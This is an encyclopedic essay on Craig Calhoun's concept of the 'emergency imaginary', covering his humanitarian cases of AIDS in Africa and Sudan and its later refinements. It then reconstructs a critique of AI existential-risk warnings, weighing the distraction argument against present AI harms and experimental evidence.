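# Craig Calhoun's "emergency imaginary" and the criticism of existential risk from AI

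## What Calhoun meant by the emergency imaginary

The American sociologist Craig Calhoun used the term "emergency imaginary" for the habit of picturing troubles as sudden, unpredictable, brief exceptions to a working order, and as needing someone to step in. He developed the idea two decades ago with wars, famines and epidemics in mind, and a dispute about artificial intelligence now gives it new interest. Some of the best-known AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, warn that the technology could end in catastrophe for all of humanity. Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru answer that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI systems already do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) calls this complaint the Distraction Argument.

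Two terms from the AI dispute need defining first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the usual definition of *existential risk* as a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This is broader than human extinction, although people who argue about AI mostly have extinction in mind, as Swoboda and colleagues point out. *Structural harm* is lasting harm that comes from the ordinary working of institutions, markets or technologies rather than from a single event. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives the example of hiring software that rejects people for reasons that track gender or race, although nobody told it to and the applicant may have no way of finding out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, add monopoly, lost jobs and the erosion of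 privacy, all of which AI could cause without an accident or obvious misuse.

### Where the idea comes from

Calhoun is University Professor of Social Sciences at Arizona State University and a former director of the London School of Economics (Arizona State University, 2026). In 2004 he was a professor of sociology and history at New York University and president of the Social Science Research Council. That March he gave the annual Sorokin Lecture at the University of Saskatchewan, and the *Canadian Review of Sociology* printed it a few months later as *A World of Emergencies*. (The university's own edition is nearly the same, but dates the lecture to 4 March rather than the journal's 5 March.) He had already published *Taking emergencies seriously* (2002), and he returned to the subject in a New York lecture, *The emergency imaginary* (2006), and in a 2010 book chapter.

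*A World of Emergencies* (Calhoun, 2004) is a lecture in honour of Pitirim Sorokin, a sociologist who wrote *Man and Society in Calamity* during the Second World War. Sorokin wanted to know how different cultures understand calamities and how calamities change the societies they strike. Calhoun took up these questions again. He thought that research on disasters had stayed a small specialism, and that sociologists who wrote about globalisation had paid it too little attention. By then, broadcasters, governments and aid agencies spoke of emergencies rather than calamities, and they used the same word for Rwanda, Colombia, the former Yugoslavia and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

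Crises labelled emergencies drew a good deal of money and manpower. Calhoun put the yearly cost of humanitarian response, excluding the military side, at up to $7 billion in the university's edition and at "tens of billions" in the journal, so the figure is uncertain. Tens of thousands of people worked in the field. The apparent compulsion to intervene struck him as most novel. He thought neither the interests of states nor theories of clashing civilisations fully explained it, and he looked for the rest of the explanation in how people had come to imagine trouble abroad.

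### A picture that helps to make its object

Calhoun takes the term "social imaginary" from the philosopher Charles Taylor. In *On Social Imaginary*, Taylor uses it for the ways people "imagine their social existence", including how they fit together with others, what they normally expect of one another, and the deeper images and norms beneath those expectations. He distinguishes an imaginary from a theory of society partly by its form, since ordinary people carry it in images, stories and legends rather than propositions. It is also shared by large groups, sometimes a whole society, whereas a theory often belongs to a small minority. Finally, an imaginary makes common practices possible. In a general election, for example, marking a piece of paper counts as voting only because each voter already understands that millions of separate choices add up to one binding decision, and that buying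 votes would be a foul. This understanding includes both how things usually go and how they ought to go.

Calhoun places "emergency" at this level, which he describes, following Taylor, as lying between explicit doctrine and habitus, the sociologists' word for know-how so ingrained that people act on it without thinking. He compares it with "nation", "corporation", "market" and "public". A corporation is not a physical object like a factory, but it can own property, owe money and sue because courts, tax offices and employees treat it as a single thing that can. In Calhoun's account, the world of nation-states came about in a similar way. People imagined the world as made up of nation-states, and made it so by acting on that idea.

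In Calhoun's account, calling a war or famine an emergency changes how it is handled. He does not lay out the mechanism in order, but the parts are in his article. Television reports a distant war as an emergency, and the pictures bring in donations and put pressure on governments. Agencies raise money by appealing for particular emergencies, and the United Nations, whose core budget covers only a small fraction of its spending, depends more and more on such appeals. In 1992 it set up an office to coordinate humanitarian affairs, which has grown in importance since. Because money and careers now depend on the category, officials have reason to treat the next war or famine as an emergency, and this limits the response, usually to something quick and short.

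Calhoun ties this to a sociological maxim, the Thomas theorem: "if men define situations as real they are real in their consequences." His own claim is somewhat stronger. The maxim could be only about the effects of a belief, true or false, whereas Calhoun holds that the way people order a situation is part of what makes it the situation it is. He treats the likeness to nation and corporation as only partial, writing that "emergency" is "beginning to assume a similar status". "Imaginary" is a noun here and does not imply that the suffering is invented. Calhoun insists that the events are real and devastating and that they demand urgent attention.

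### The definition and the three distortions

Calhoun defines "emergency" as a way of picturing troubling events that stresses "their apparent unpredictability, abnormality and brevity". This picture implies that a response is necessary and that the response is intervention, which in turn assumes that the emergency can and should be managed. The word "apparent" is important because a war or epidemic can be pictured as unpredictable, abnormal and brief without being so. Calhoun says that they usually are not, and he identifies three ways in which the picture distorts.

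One of Calhoun's claims is that people who speak of an emergency make human-caused events look natural. He cites a list of 25 then-current emergencies, of which 23 were connected with armed conflict. The other two were a drought in the Horn of Africa, which conflict had made worse, and a crisis in southern Africa that combined drought and floods with AIDS and malaria. Red Cross figures for 1991 to 2000 also show the importance of conflict. Ostensibly natural disasters killed at least 665,598 people and technological ones, such as factory explosions and train crashes, killed another 86,923, while conflict and its effects on civilians killed more than 2.3 million. Calhoun questions even the category of natural disaster, since people build on flood plains and strip the land of trees, and he quotes the line "God makes droughts, but people make famines." The numbers are good evidence about what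 causes emergencies, but weaker evidence about what people who use the word are thinking. For that, Calhoun relies on his own reading of news coverage, official definitions and aid appeals, without a survey or a systematic count.

The emergency imaginary also distorts time, and this distortion matters most for the later argument about AI. It presents emergencies as sudden, unpredictable and short, when they are usually clusters of events that develop gradually, could have been foreseen, and last a long time. The conflict between Israelis and Palestinians was still called an emergency after half a century. In a footnote, Calhoun cites the political scientist Nicolas van de Walle's observation that some African countries had set up permanent "stabilization ministries" and were rescheduling their debts almost every year, a procedure once meant for exceptional cases. Calhoun's longest examples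 are AIDS in Africa and the wars in Sudan.

When Calhoun calls emergencies predictable, he means the kinds of trouble and who is exposed to them, not the dates. He writes that refugees, infectious diseases and ethnic conflicts are not rare, and that each sort of emergency is "at least partially predictable". If a city's buildings cannot withstand an earthquake, for example, their collapse is no surprise, even if no one could have predicted the date. He also qualifies the claim, with "usually" in the journal and "commonly" in the university's edition. A single disaster that no one could have foreseen would therefore not refute him.

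The remaining distortion concerns place. People locate an emergency in a single country when forces from all over the world have helped to produce it. Calhoun traces the Rwandan catastrophe partly to a collapse of coffee prices on the world market, and the break-up of Yugoslavia partly to its central government's debts. Commentators instead blamed the wars of the 1990s on ancient ethnic hatreds, an explanation that excuses everyone outside. Onlookers also overlook their own position. The idea of managing emergencies is held mainly in the countries that send money and relief workers, such as the United States, Canada, Japan and the members of the European Union. Yet those who hold it take it for a view from nowhere, or from "an impossible everywhere", as if an aid official or a television viewer in Toronto had no position in the world economy that produced the trouble.

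### The smoothly running world behind the picture

An emergency is an exception to a normal state of affairs, which Calhoun describes in detail. He says that people who think in emergencies assume something like a well-oiled "normal" system in which business, politics and the weather all interact as they should. In this view, something occasionally goes wrong in one place, which he compares to a stroke caused by plaque in the global arteries or a little too much pressure in one of the global boiler rooms. Somebody must then act fast to compensate, after which the system runs as before.

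He finds the same assumption in the field's standard phrases. Researchers at the end of the 1990s wrote of a "wave" of emergencies, which implies that something from outside had struck an orderly system. Others asked for better early warning, as though a feedback mechanism had begun to fail. Calhoun grants that the end of the Cold War may have upset things for a time. But the emergencies multiplied as globalisation spread and intensified, which suggests to him that the system was producing them in its normal operation. The timing does not prove this. His stronger support comes from particular cases, in which he traces outside money, arms, debt and prices.

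The picture also comforts those who hold it. Calhoun includes himself among the citizens of rich countries who "affirm our own shaky normality" by calling distant troubles emergencies. If they see wars and famines as exceptions, they can believe that the world's ordinary arrangements are sound and will last. He thinks the comfort is partial, since the same picture "feeds unfocussed fear even as it reassures".

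Calhoun argues instead that "emergencies have become normal." He quotes the critic Walter Benjamin, who wrote in 1940 that the state of emergency is "not the exception but the rule". Benjamin was writing about fascism, a single huge emergency that his contemporaries wanted to treat as a detour from progress. Calhoun is describing many small emergencies, each dismissed as exceptional, which come so often that aid agencies complain of "emergency fatigue". He also draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex technical systems. Any one accident may still be a surprise, but some systems are so complex that accidents are bound to happen, so planners often do better to design for failure than to seek a system that never fails. Calhoun would likewise plan for emergencies, try to make them rarer, and keep sending help in the meantime, because most of the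 underlying problems have no ready solution.

### Crisis, disaster and risk

Calhoun distinguishes "emergency" from several words that overlap with it, some more firmly than others. A *crisis* implies a turning point that leads to some kind of resolution, as when a patient in crisis either recovers or dies. An emergency is just as urgent, but the word implies nothing about where it is heading. Calhoun does not keep strictly to this distinction, since near the end of the article he lists "crises" and "catastrophes" as close analogues of emergencies.

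*Disaster* is a much older idea than *emergency*. The word's Latin root refers to the stars, and a disaster was what befell people when the stars that guided their fate fell out of alignment. Everything in the world was thought to correspond to everything else, so misfortune had a meaning, even if only God knew it. The Romans attributed misfortune to Fortuna, whose statue they kept veiled because she was supposed to be ashamed of her caprice. It was hubris to think that human action could control what she decreed. People who call a famine an emergency refuse to accept it as fate, and the word implies that someone must act.

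Calhoun stresses that the modern sense of *risk* is statistical. It concerns the chances of harm, and once people think in chances they begin to think about managing them. He does not draw a formal contrast between risk and emergency, but one follows from this account. A risk is a probability that an insurer or a ministry can work out beforehand over many cases, whereas an emergency is a particular event that happens suddenly and must be dealt with now. The emergency imaginary draws on both sides of the modern attitude, anxiety in the face of risk and a pervasive faith that problems can be managed.

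The article comes closest to existential risk in this passage, though the passage does not mention AI. Calhoun writes that human beings have a "historically unprecedented capacity to destroy the world", but he is not sure that they live in greater daily fear because of it. He adds that longer lives in rich countries suggest that people there face less risk, in many senses, than their ancestors did. He concludes only that one should study how people conceive of particular threats and how fear comes to be distributed among them.

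### Emergencies that have not happened yet

Nearly all of Calhoun's examples are of suffering already under way. The exception is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Many commentators were then calling the United States an empire, some of them with approval. Calhoun thought the description imprecise, because empires expand and stay, whereas the United States had shown itself eager to leave the places it "policed" and had set early deadlines for getting out of Iraq. He proposed to understand the invasion less as conquest or the defeat of an enemy than as one step in managing "a world of emergencies—actual and threatened". On this reading, the United States was trying to limit the harm that instability might do later. Calhoun leaves open whether pre-emptive war was a good idea. He offers the reading as an interpretation, without documents from the people who made the decision, and allows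 that defeating enemies and conquering territory may have played their part.

The words "and threatened" extend the idea considerably. An emergency in Calhoun's main sense has already begun, and the distortion lies in what people leave out about its past and its likely duration. A threatened emergency is so far only a forecast. It cannot be unpredictable in quite the same sense, because anyone who wants to forestall it has already predicted it, though perhaps without a date or place. The corollary still holds, and may even be stronger, since people who expect an emergency can call for intervention before there is anything to relieve. There is also more room for abuse. Calhoun denies that emergencies are merely devices for frightening and mobilising the public, as in fascism or Orwell's *1984*, but he fears that the US Department of Homeland Security's colour-coded terror alerts, which warned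 of attacks still to come, may have been just that. He does not say how to tell a sound warning from a manufactured one.

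## What emergency thinking does, in Calhoun's own cases

Calhoun examines the effects of emergency thinking mainly through two examples, AIDS in Africa and the wars in Sudan. Both were ongoing when he wrote, and his figures date from the early 2000s.

### AIDS in Africa

In his 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush described AIDS in Africa as an emergency and promised more American help. According to the United Nations figures that Calhoun cites, 28 million of the world's 40 million people with HIV then lived in Africa. AIDS killed about three times as many people every day as the attacks of 11 September 2001 had. Calhoun did not think Bush was exaggerating, but he objected that anyone who sees the epidemic only as an emergency underestimates it.

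Calhoun thinks emergency responses to AIDS miss a change in how whole societies work. He expected the disease to kill more than 30 per cent of the population in several countries, and most of the dying would need long-term care. Women did most of the nursing, and many left school or paid work to do it. Infections were also rising faster among women than among men. About 14 million children were orphans. Farming was at risk too, partly because there were too few workers and partly because parents died before they could teach their children the traditional techniques. Many of these problems would remain even if a campaign cut new infections.

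Calhoun thought that calling the HIV epidemic an emergency led governments and agencies to concentrate on preventing infection and managing treatment in the short term, and to neglect inequality and the rebuilding of societies. The case shows convincingly that the epidemic was more than an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that the label had this effect. Calhoun says there had been "precious little action" despite all the talk of an emergency, so there was not yet much of a response for the label to distort. Drug treatment is also an odd example of short-term thinking, since people with HIV have to take the drugs for life.

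### Sudan

By 2004, Sudan had been in civil war for all but 11 of its nearly 50 years of independence. Since fighting resumed in 1983, more than 2 million people had died and 4 to 5 million had lost their homes. Aid agencies call a disaster like this a *complex emergency*, meaning that it has several causes and parties and usually involves armed conflict.

Calhoun accepts that religion, language and ethnicity mattered in the war between Sudan's mainly Muslim, Arabic-speaking north and its non-Muslim south. But he denies that they explain it, though outsiders often attribute such wars to ancient ethnic hatred. European colonial powers had drawn the borders of a country with no earlier history as a state. Wars in Ethiopia and Uganda then drove hundreds of thousands of refugees into Sudan and made weapons and military training easy to get. Oil discovered in the south gave the northern government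 a strong reason to hold on to the region, and by 2004 oil was paying for more than $1 million of military spending a day. Most of that oil went to the world's richer countries.

Relief may have helped to keep the war going. Calhoun relies on Randolph Martin, who wrote in 2002 that UN agencies, governments and charities had become "unwitting accomplices" to the slaughter. When outsiders feed and treat civilians, the government and the rebels don't have to, and both feel less pressure to settle. Aid rivalled the estimated $500 million a year that the government earned from oil. Both sides also became good at manipulating donors, who tended to arrive after the television cameras and knew little about the country. Some evangelical Christian groups, many of them American, spent millions of dollars a year buying people out of slavery. Calhoun judges that this only encouraged more abductions.

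The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology describes the same problem in other wars, where armed groups have diverted aid or recruited soldiers in refugee camps. Showing that relief prolonged the Sudanese war is harder, because nobody knows what the two sides would have done without it. Calhoun writes only that relief "may" have prolonged the conflict, and he presents the claim about reduced pressure as Martin's opinion.

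Calhoun was working in Khartoum when the fighting resumed, and he later helped build a computer system for the Sudanese government to track its aid. There were so many relief organisations that officials could not keep count of them or of the goods they brought in. Even middle-ranking staff of donor agencies expected to see ministers in person. He and his colleagues tried and failed to get the donors to coordinate. The government found it increasingly hard to function, which he gives as one reason it fell. He concludes that failing states are a major cause of emergencies, and that the usual way of handling emergencies weakens those states further, so the crises return.

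As the war between north and south neared a settlement, mass killing began in Darfur, in the west. Agencies and reporters described it as a conflict between Arabs and black Africans. Calhoun objects that there was little visible difference between the groups and that the victims were Muslims like their killers. More importantly, the government had mobilized the militias and armed many of them because it was worried about political opposition. The racial story allowed it to pose as the victim of a sudden emergency that it could not have predicted.

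### Money, politics and the people in the pictures

Calhoun thinks that emergencies draw money away from long-term development, and that even relief becomes too short-term. Television covers new disasters with dramatic footage more readily than the slow work of recovery, and donors tend to follow the coverage. When East Timor was the leading emergency, governments met in Tokyo and pledged help, but four years later most of the money had not arrived. In *The Idea of Emergency* (2010), Calhoun writes that most of the agencies the UN created in its first forty years were for development, but that from the 1990s emergencies took up more and more of its work. Emergency thinking was not the only cause, because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had meanwhile taken over much of the development work. *Living in Emergency* (2010), a blog post from New York University's Development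 Research Institute, draws on Calhoun to argue more sharply that emergency rhetoric turns problems that expose the limits of development into "exceptions" for charities to manage cheaply.

Calhoun also argues that both usual responses, management and charity, hide politics. A manager who treats a famine as a fault in the system does not ask voters whether they want a different system. A relief worker helps whoever is suffering, whatever their politics. In *The Imperative to Reduce Suffering*, Calhoun recalls the Congolese city of Goma, to which a million Hutu refugees fled from Rwanda in 1994. Aid workers there had to ask themselves whether this neutrality meant treating wounded militiamen who would go back to killing. Neutrality does have a practical purpose, because it persuades armed men to let doctors through. Donors also present aid as a gift from one human being to another, so no one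 asks whether a particular country owes something for its part in the trouble.

In emergency thinking, the people who suffer appear as helpless victims. Calhoun says the ideal victim is a woman or a child, not an active man. In the 2010 chapter, he describes how editors and fundraisers sort through tens of thousands of photographs and choose pictures so alike that they could come from almost anywhere. Neighbours, relatives and friends provide most of the care in an emergency, as most aid workers know, but viewers see foreigners bringing help.

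Calhoun regards the Tokyo meeting as partly a ritual in which the governments of rich countries reassured themselves that crises can be managed and that their own nations are good. He worries that when the help does not work, people who expected a practical problem with a practical solution may lose confidence and give up.

### Relief, root causes and normal accidents

Calhoun does not conclude from this that agencies should stop sending relief. He admires the people who deliver it, and he takes seriously their view that saving a life is right in itself, whatever it does for the longer term. The sociologist Max Weber called this kind of reasoning "value rationality". When advocates of development say that it is better to teach people to fish than to give them a fish, relief workers answer, Calhoun reports, that someone who dies today will not learn to fish tomorrow.

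He is also more sceptical about root causes than one might expect. In *The Imperative to Reduce Suffering*, he writes that people who look for the root of each conflict tend to find something local, such as an abusive dictator or a gun-runner, and may overlook what the rest of the world contributed. He thinks some doubt about master plans for ending war and poverty is "warranted".

Calhoun recommends better planning, modelled on Charles Perrow's advice to design complex technical systems assuming that accidents will happen. In humanitarian work, this would mean having organisations stay in crisis-prone regions between emergencies and strengthening local governments and civic groups, but Calhoun found too little of either.

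Calhoun does not discuss one limit of the comparison, which is that governments and militias start wars on purpose, and some of them profit, whereas nobody intends an accident. Better arrangements for coping do not change their motives and, if Martin is right about Sudan, might even make it easier to go on fighting. People who expect emergencies may also learn to put up with them. Aid agencies had begun to rely more on the abilities of local people and less on the idea that a crisis is an exception. ASPR (2019), an Austrian peace centre, warned that this could turn crisis into "the new normality" in its summary of a discussion with Thea Hilhorst, a professor of humanitarian aid in Rotterdam.

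### What changed in 2010

In *The Idea of Emergency*, Calhoun traces the emergency imaginary to religious charity, colonial rule and the nineteenth-century belief in progress. Charity was a moral way of relating to the poor but not necessarily a way of ending poverty. Colonial rule divided the world into people who act and people who are acted upon. Believers in progress expected good administration to make emergencies rarer. Humanitarian work later grew quickly as the protest politics of the 1960s faded, and many of its early leaders were disillusioned left-wing activists. This complicates the earlier argument about money and politics. If people turned to emergencies because they had already lost faith in development and political struggle, emergency thinking is partly a result of that loss and not only a cause of it.

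Calhoun also loosens the definition, now describing emergencies as events that people take to be sudden, unpredictable and "brief, or at least very urgent", although in his conclusion he goes back to describing them as brief. The looser wording includes troubles that everyone knows will last. He also applies the idea outside humanitarian work, to a sudden shortage of money in financial markets or a "rogue" state's moves to acquire nuclear weapons.

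Calhoun writes that there are usually early warnings of an emergency and that some observers see it coming, but that this does little to change the general feeling of surprise. The Ethiopian famine of 1984–85 came at the end of a cycle of drought that went back to the 1960s, and the government had been putting more pressure on the countryside since the late 1970s. The famine still seemed sudden, because reports of slowly worsening conditions rarely make headlines.

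In 2004 Calhoun wrote that natural disasters had increased and that emergencies had multiplied as globalisation spread. The later chapter, from 2010, is more cautious, finding it unclear whether the previous thirty years had seen more natural disasters, deaths from war or suffering than earlier times. This uncertainty strengthens his claim that the prominence of emergencies needs a cultural explanation, since a rise in suffering may not account for it, and weakens any argument that globalisation must be producing emergencies because the two grew together.

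The chapter also casts some doubt on planning as a remedy. Calhoun now says outright that the managerial response aims to restore the existing order rather than change it, and he counts insurance and "preparedness" among the measures that leave it unchanged. In 2004 he had wanted both better planning and fewer emergencies. Together, the two texts suggest that preparation is worthwhile but can't replace reform.

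### Who gets to call something an emergency

Later scholars have mostly refined Calhoun's idea rather than attacked it. Rubenstein (2015), in *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action*, cites his 2010 chapter as background and proposes to study emergency claims, including who makes them, to whom, and whether the audience accepts them. Both weak and powerful groups can make such claims, sometimes about the same problem. In 2014 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called gun violence in Chicago an "emergency state" and complained that there was no plan for reconstruction, while the journalist Roland Martin wanted the National Guard sent in. Rubenstein argues that people who make these claims need to point to a historical benchmark. This disadvantages people whose situation has always been bad.

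Rubenstein also gives a little of the systematic evidence that Calhoun's account lacks. In Google's counts of phrases in English-language books, "permanent crisis" and "chronic crisis" are more common than "permanent emergency" and "chronic emergency", even allowing for the greater overall frequency of "crisis". This fits Calhoun's view that people think of emergencies as short. "Impending disaster" is about fifty times as common as "impending emergency", so writers seem to use "emergency" mostly for trouble that has already begun.

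Some geographers go further and want to reclaim the word "emergency". *Slow emergencies* (Anderson, Grove and colleagues, 2019) does not cite Calhoun but starts from a similar observation. Its main case is Maralinga in South Australia, where Britain tested atomic weapons in the 1950s and 1960s on the homeland of the Pitjantjatjara Anangu people. Survivors and their families still live with high rates of cancer, contaminated land and the loss of their home. The paper draws on Rob Nixon's term *slow violence*, meaning gradual, dispersed harm that people seldom recognise as violence. It defines a slow emergency as a situation that wears people down over time, goes largely unnoticed as an event and closes off their hopes of a better future. Those affected, or people speaking for them, also claim that others should treat the situation as an emergency. Some of the same geographers later applied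 the idea to COVID-19. *The uneven distribution of futurity* (Grove, Rickards and colleagues) observes that the pandemic came in fits and starts and blurred the line between emergency and normal life.

Anderson and colleagues disagree with Calhoun about what the word "emergency" can do. He mostly describes how emergencies look to distant and prosperous onlookers, whereas they are interested in people who use the word about their own lives in the hope that someone will finally act. They admit that officials often ignore such claims and that governments make claims of their own. In 2007 the Australian government sent the military into 73 Aboriginal communities in the name of an emergency. Calhoun concedes part of their case in his 2010 chapter, where he accepts that emergencies attract attention and money largely because they feel immediate. That is a good reason for people with an old grievance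 to want the word. But on his account, the resulting help is likely to be brief and to leave the causes unaddressed.

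## The argument against treating AI risk as an emergency

A critic could turn Calhoun's complaint about famine relief against the people who warn that AI may wipe out humanity. No published work appears to do this, so the argument here is a reconstruction. The critics in this section make parts of it for their own reasons. Gleiberman comes nearest to the subject in *Effective Altruism*, which criticizes the movement of that name, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Gleiberman argues that the movement's leaders and funders want people to accept transhumanism (using technology to move beyond ordinary human limits) as a natural extension of foreign aid, and that warnings about AI are part of their strategy. This charge concerns hidden aims and does not depend on whether anyone pictures AI as an emergency.

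The reconstructed argument has three premises:

1. People who warn of existential risk from AI present it as a sudden and exceptional event.
2. The main harms of AI are gradual and foreseeable, and they come from ordinary business.
3. The picture of a sudden catastrophe draws attention, money and legislation away from the gradual harms.

The critic concludes that the emergency picture distorts priorities, but this follows only if the gradual harms deserve a larger share of attention than they get. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility could agree that the warnings draw money away from other problems and argue that this is justified.

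### One sentence about extinction

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others. The signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in *AI going rogue?* that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning that September in a speech to the European Parliament.

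The signatories did not use the word "emergency" or say when or how fast an extinction might happen, but some readers still heard alarm in their statement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticizes a "tone of maximal emergency" that seems meant to drown out other priorities, such as racial bias in facial recognition and the exploitation of workers who help to build AI systems. The statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war gives this reading some support, because governments keep emergency plans for both. The word "alongside" counts against it, because the signatories were asking for AI risk to be one priority among others, although none of the others they named is a present harm from AI.

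Other sources connect AI with emergency more directly. Atoosa Kasirzadeh observes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that people conventionally portray AI catastrophes as "decisive, large-scale events". According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should set up early warning and "emergency response" systems for AI. A writer in New Humanist worries that fear of superintelligence could lead democracies to adopt emergency powers and suspend freedoms.

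### How researchers and campaigners picture the danger

Bareis and colleagues examined what scholars take for granted when they write about AI escaping human control. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction" together with AI. The search returned 233 items. They removed duplicates, screened the abstracts and dropped off-topic papers, which left 81. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

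Many of the papers define AI by comparing it with human beings. Many also tie the loss of control to consciousness or sentience, without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Forecasts of dates and probabilities are very common. Some authors describe a sudden leap, including one who suggests that human-level AI could be "a momentary flash" on the way to superintelligence. Bareis and colleagues think this picture has a psychological effect, because it leaves humanity little time to act. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which AI depends.

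That last finding resembles Calhoun's description of a world that runs smoothly until trouble breaks in from outside. Most of these papers likewise present AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply grow, and they hardly mention the companies that build it or the investors who fund it. The forecasts fit Calhoun's account less well, because people who predict a date for a catastrophe are not treating it as unpredictable.

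The review has limits. Bareis and colleagues mostly write of "many" or "some" papers without giving counts. They left out blogs and books, though they acknowledge that much of the debate takes place there. Their search terms would miss technical papers on AI safety that never mention extinction. The search closed in September 2024, before the release of much more capable systems.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) use a concept related to Calhoun's, the *sociotechnical imaginary*. Following the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, they define it as a shared vision of a desirable future that people expect science and technology to help bring about. They compared three manifesto-like texts. The first is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction. The second is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI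 to develop faster. The third is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on harm to marginalised people. They examined how each text portrays the future, present society, the role of science and people's ability to change course.

MIRI's writers expect a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals to destroy humanity unless governments cooperate on something like a global "off switch". Oldenburg and Papyshev read this as a stark choice between drastic action and annihilation, which is close to the demand for intervention that Calhoun found in talk of emergencies. But they see a similar pattern in the other two texts. Andreessen treats free markets and new technology as the only way to achieve prosperity, and DAIR's researchers expect AI to entrench inequality unless communities organise against it. On their reading, all three texts present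 the future as dependent on radical action now.

If that is right, critics of existential risk can't treat urgency as unique to their opponents. But three texts are a small sample, and MIRI's is far more fatalistic than the one-sentence statement that many people signed in 2023.

### Harm in the ordinary course of business

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) lists five kinds of harm that AI already causes: biased decisions, false statements from chatbots, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and loss of privacy. Some of its examples are isolated mistakes, such as a brief full of precedents invented by ChatGPT, for which a US court fined a lawyer $5,000. Other harms accumulate unnoticed. The World Economic Forum reported in 2018 that an average American household could generate a piece of data every six seconds, while an average household in Mozambique,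 where about 90 per cent of people had no internet access, generated none. Developers who train and test AI systems on such data leave out most Mozambicans, even if nobody decides to exclude them.

Rob Nixon's idea of slow violence helps explain why harm of this kind attracts little notice. Utz (2026), in *Environmental Slow AI*, reads Nixon as concerned more with perception than with speed. People fail to recognise harm that occurs far from its cause, long after it, or in a form that does not make the news, and this protects those responsible. Utz applies the idea to the energy and water that AI systems use. Someone who types a question into a chatbot does not see the data centre that processes it, the cooling equipment or the factories that made the chips.

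In a single month, training OpenAI's GPT-4 consumed 6 per cent of the water in the city of West Des Moines, Iowa, according to research that Utz cites. This did not result from an accident or misuse. Computers that train a large model give off heat, data centre operators can cool them with water, and planners have to arrange the supply beforehand. The case therefore fits the description of foreseeable harm from ordinary business.

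It is a weaker example of gradual harm, because one month of training is a burst of activity and a share of the city's consumption does not show whether anyone had too little. Everyday use accumulates. Utz cites research indicating that, for widely used models, answering users now takes at least as much energy as training.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, mentions a clearer case of injury to particular people: a health-care algorithm in actual use that referred too few Black patients for care. A patient who never gets a referral may not know that an algorithm was involved.

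These cases show that AI does lasting harm in the ordinary course of business. The critics are right that this is AI's main harm if only past harm counts, because AI has not caused anything like the catastrophe that the signatories fear. But if possible harm counts too, weighted by its probability, even a modest chance of extinction could outweigh the rest. Jecker and colleagues anticipate this reply and cite a *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists in answer. In it, 58 per cent worried that AI tools could entrench bias and 69 per cent that they encourage people to rely on patterns without understanding. But the poll was about AI in science, so it can't settle how to weigh bias against extinction.

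Slow harm can also be treated as an emergency, as the geographers who write about slow emergencies point out. *Emergency Futures* opens with another example, in which Black Lives Matter activists interrupted a political meeting in Phoenix, Arizona, to draw attention to slow and fast violence by the state. Someone who declared biased algorithms an emergency would be competing for the label rather than objecting to its use.

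### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Swoboda and colleagues use the name "Distraction Argument" for the claim that warnings about extinction from AI draw attention away from more immediate threats. Jecker and colleagues argue at length that extinction grabs headlines, so people give it too much weight and overlook those threats. They are also troubled that technology executives, who profit from AI, lead so much of the public debate about its ethics. They make the same complaint about other possible catastrophes, which they find "conspicuously absent" from most discussions of existential risk from AI. The 2023 statement, which they quote, is a counterexample, since its signatories named both pandemics and nuclear war.

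Jecker and colleagues also object that the people who claim to speak for all humanity come from a narrow group, mostly white, male and Western. Calhoun similarly criticized those who manage emergencies from rich countries and mistake their own position for a view from nowhere. Jecker and colleagues propose a moderate remedy, which is to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns. But they do not measure how much attention present harms received before and after the warnings became common. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, who make their case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, are themselves AI researchers. The magazine that published them summarized their case with similar caution, writing that a focus on extinction "may" prevent action on dangers to society today.

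Some prominent people do rank the two kinds of harm. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance and answered that after extinction all the other issues "cease to even matter". Silva also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called the possibility that AI will replace humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". It doesn't follow that people who hear such statements come to care less about bias.

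In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who came from the United States and Britain according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. If the warnings distract people, those who saw the catastrophe headlines should have become less worried about present harms.

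The headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophe but did not change their concern about present harms. Participants were still much more worried about immediate risks than about existential ones.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that this shows the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, concluding only, in a University of Zurich press release, that a public debate about distant dangers need not make people less alert to present ones. Her caution is sensible, because a person can worry about extinction and biased hiring software at the same time, but a research grant or an hour of parliamentary time spent on one is not available for the other. Reading headlines in a survey is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

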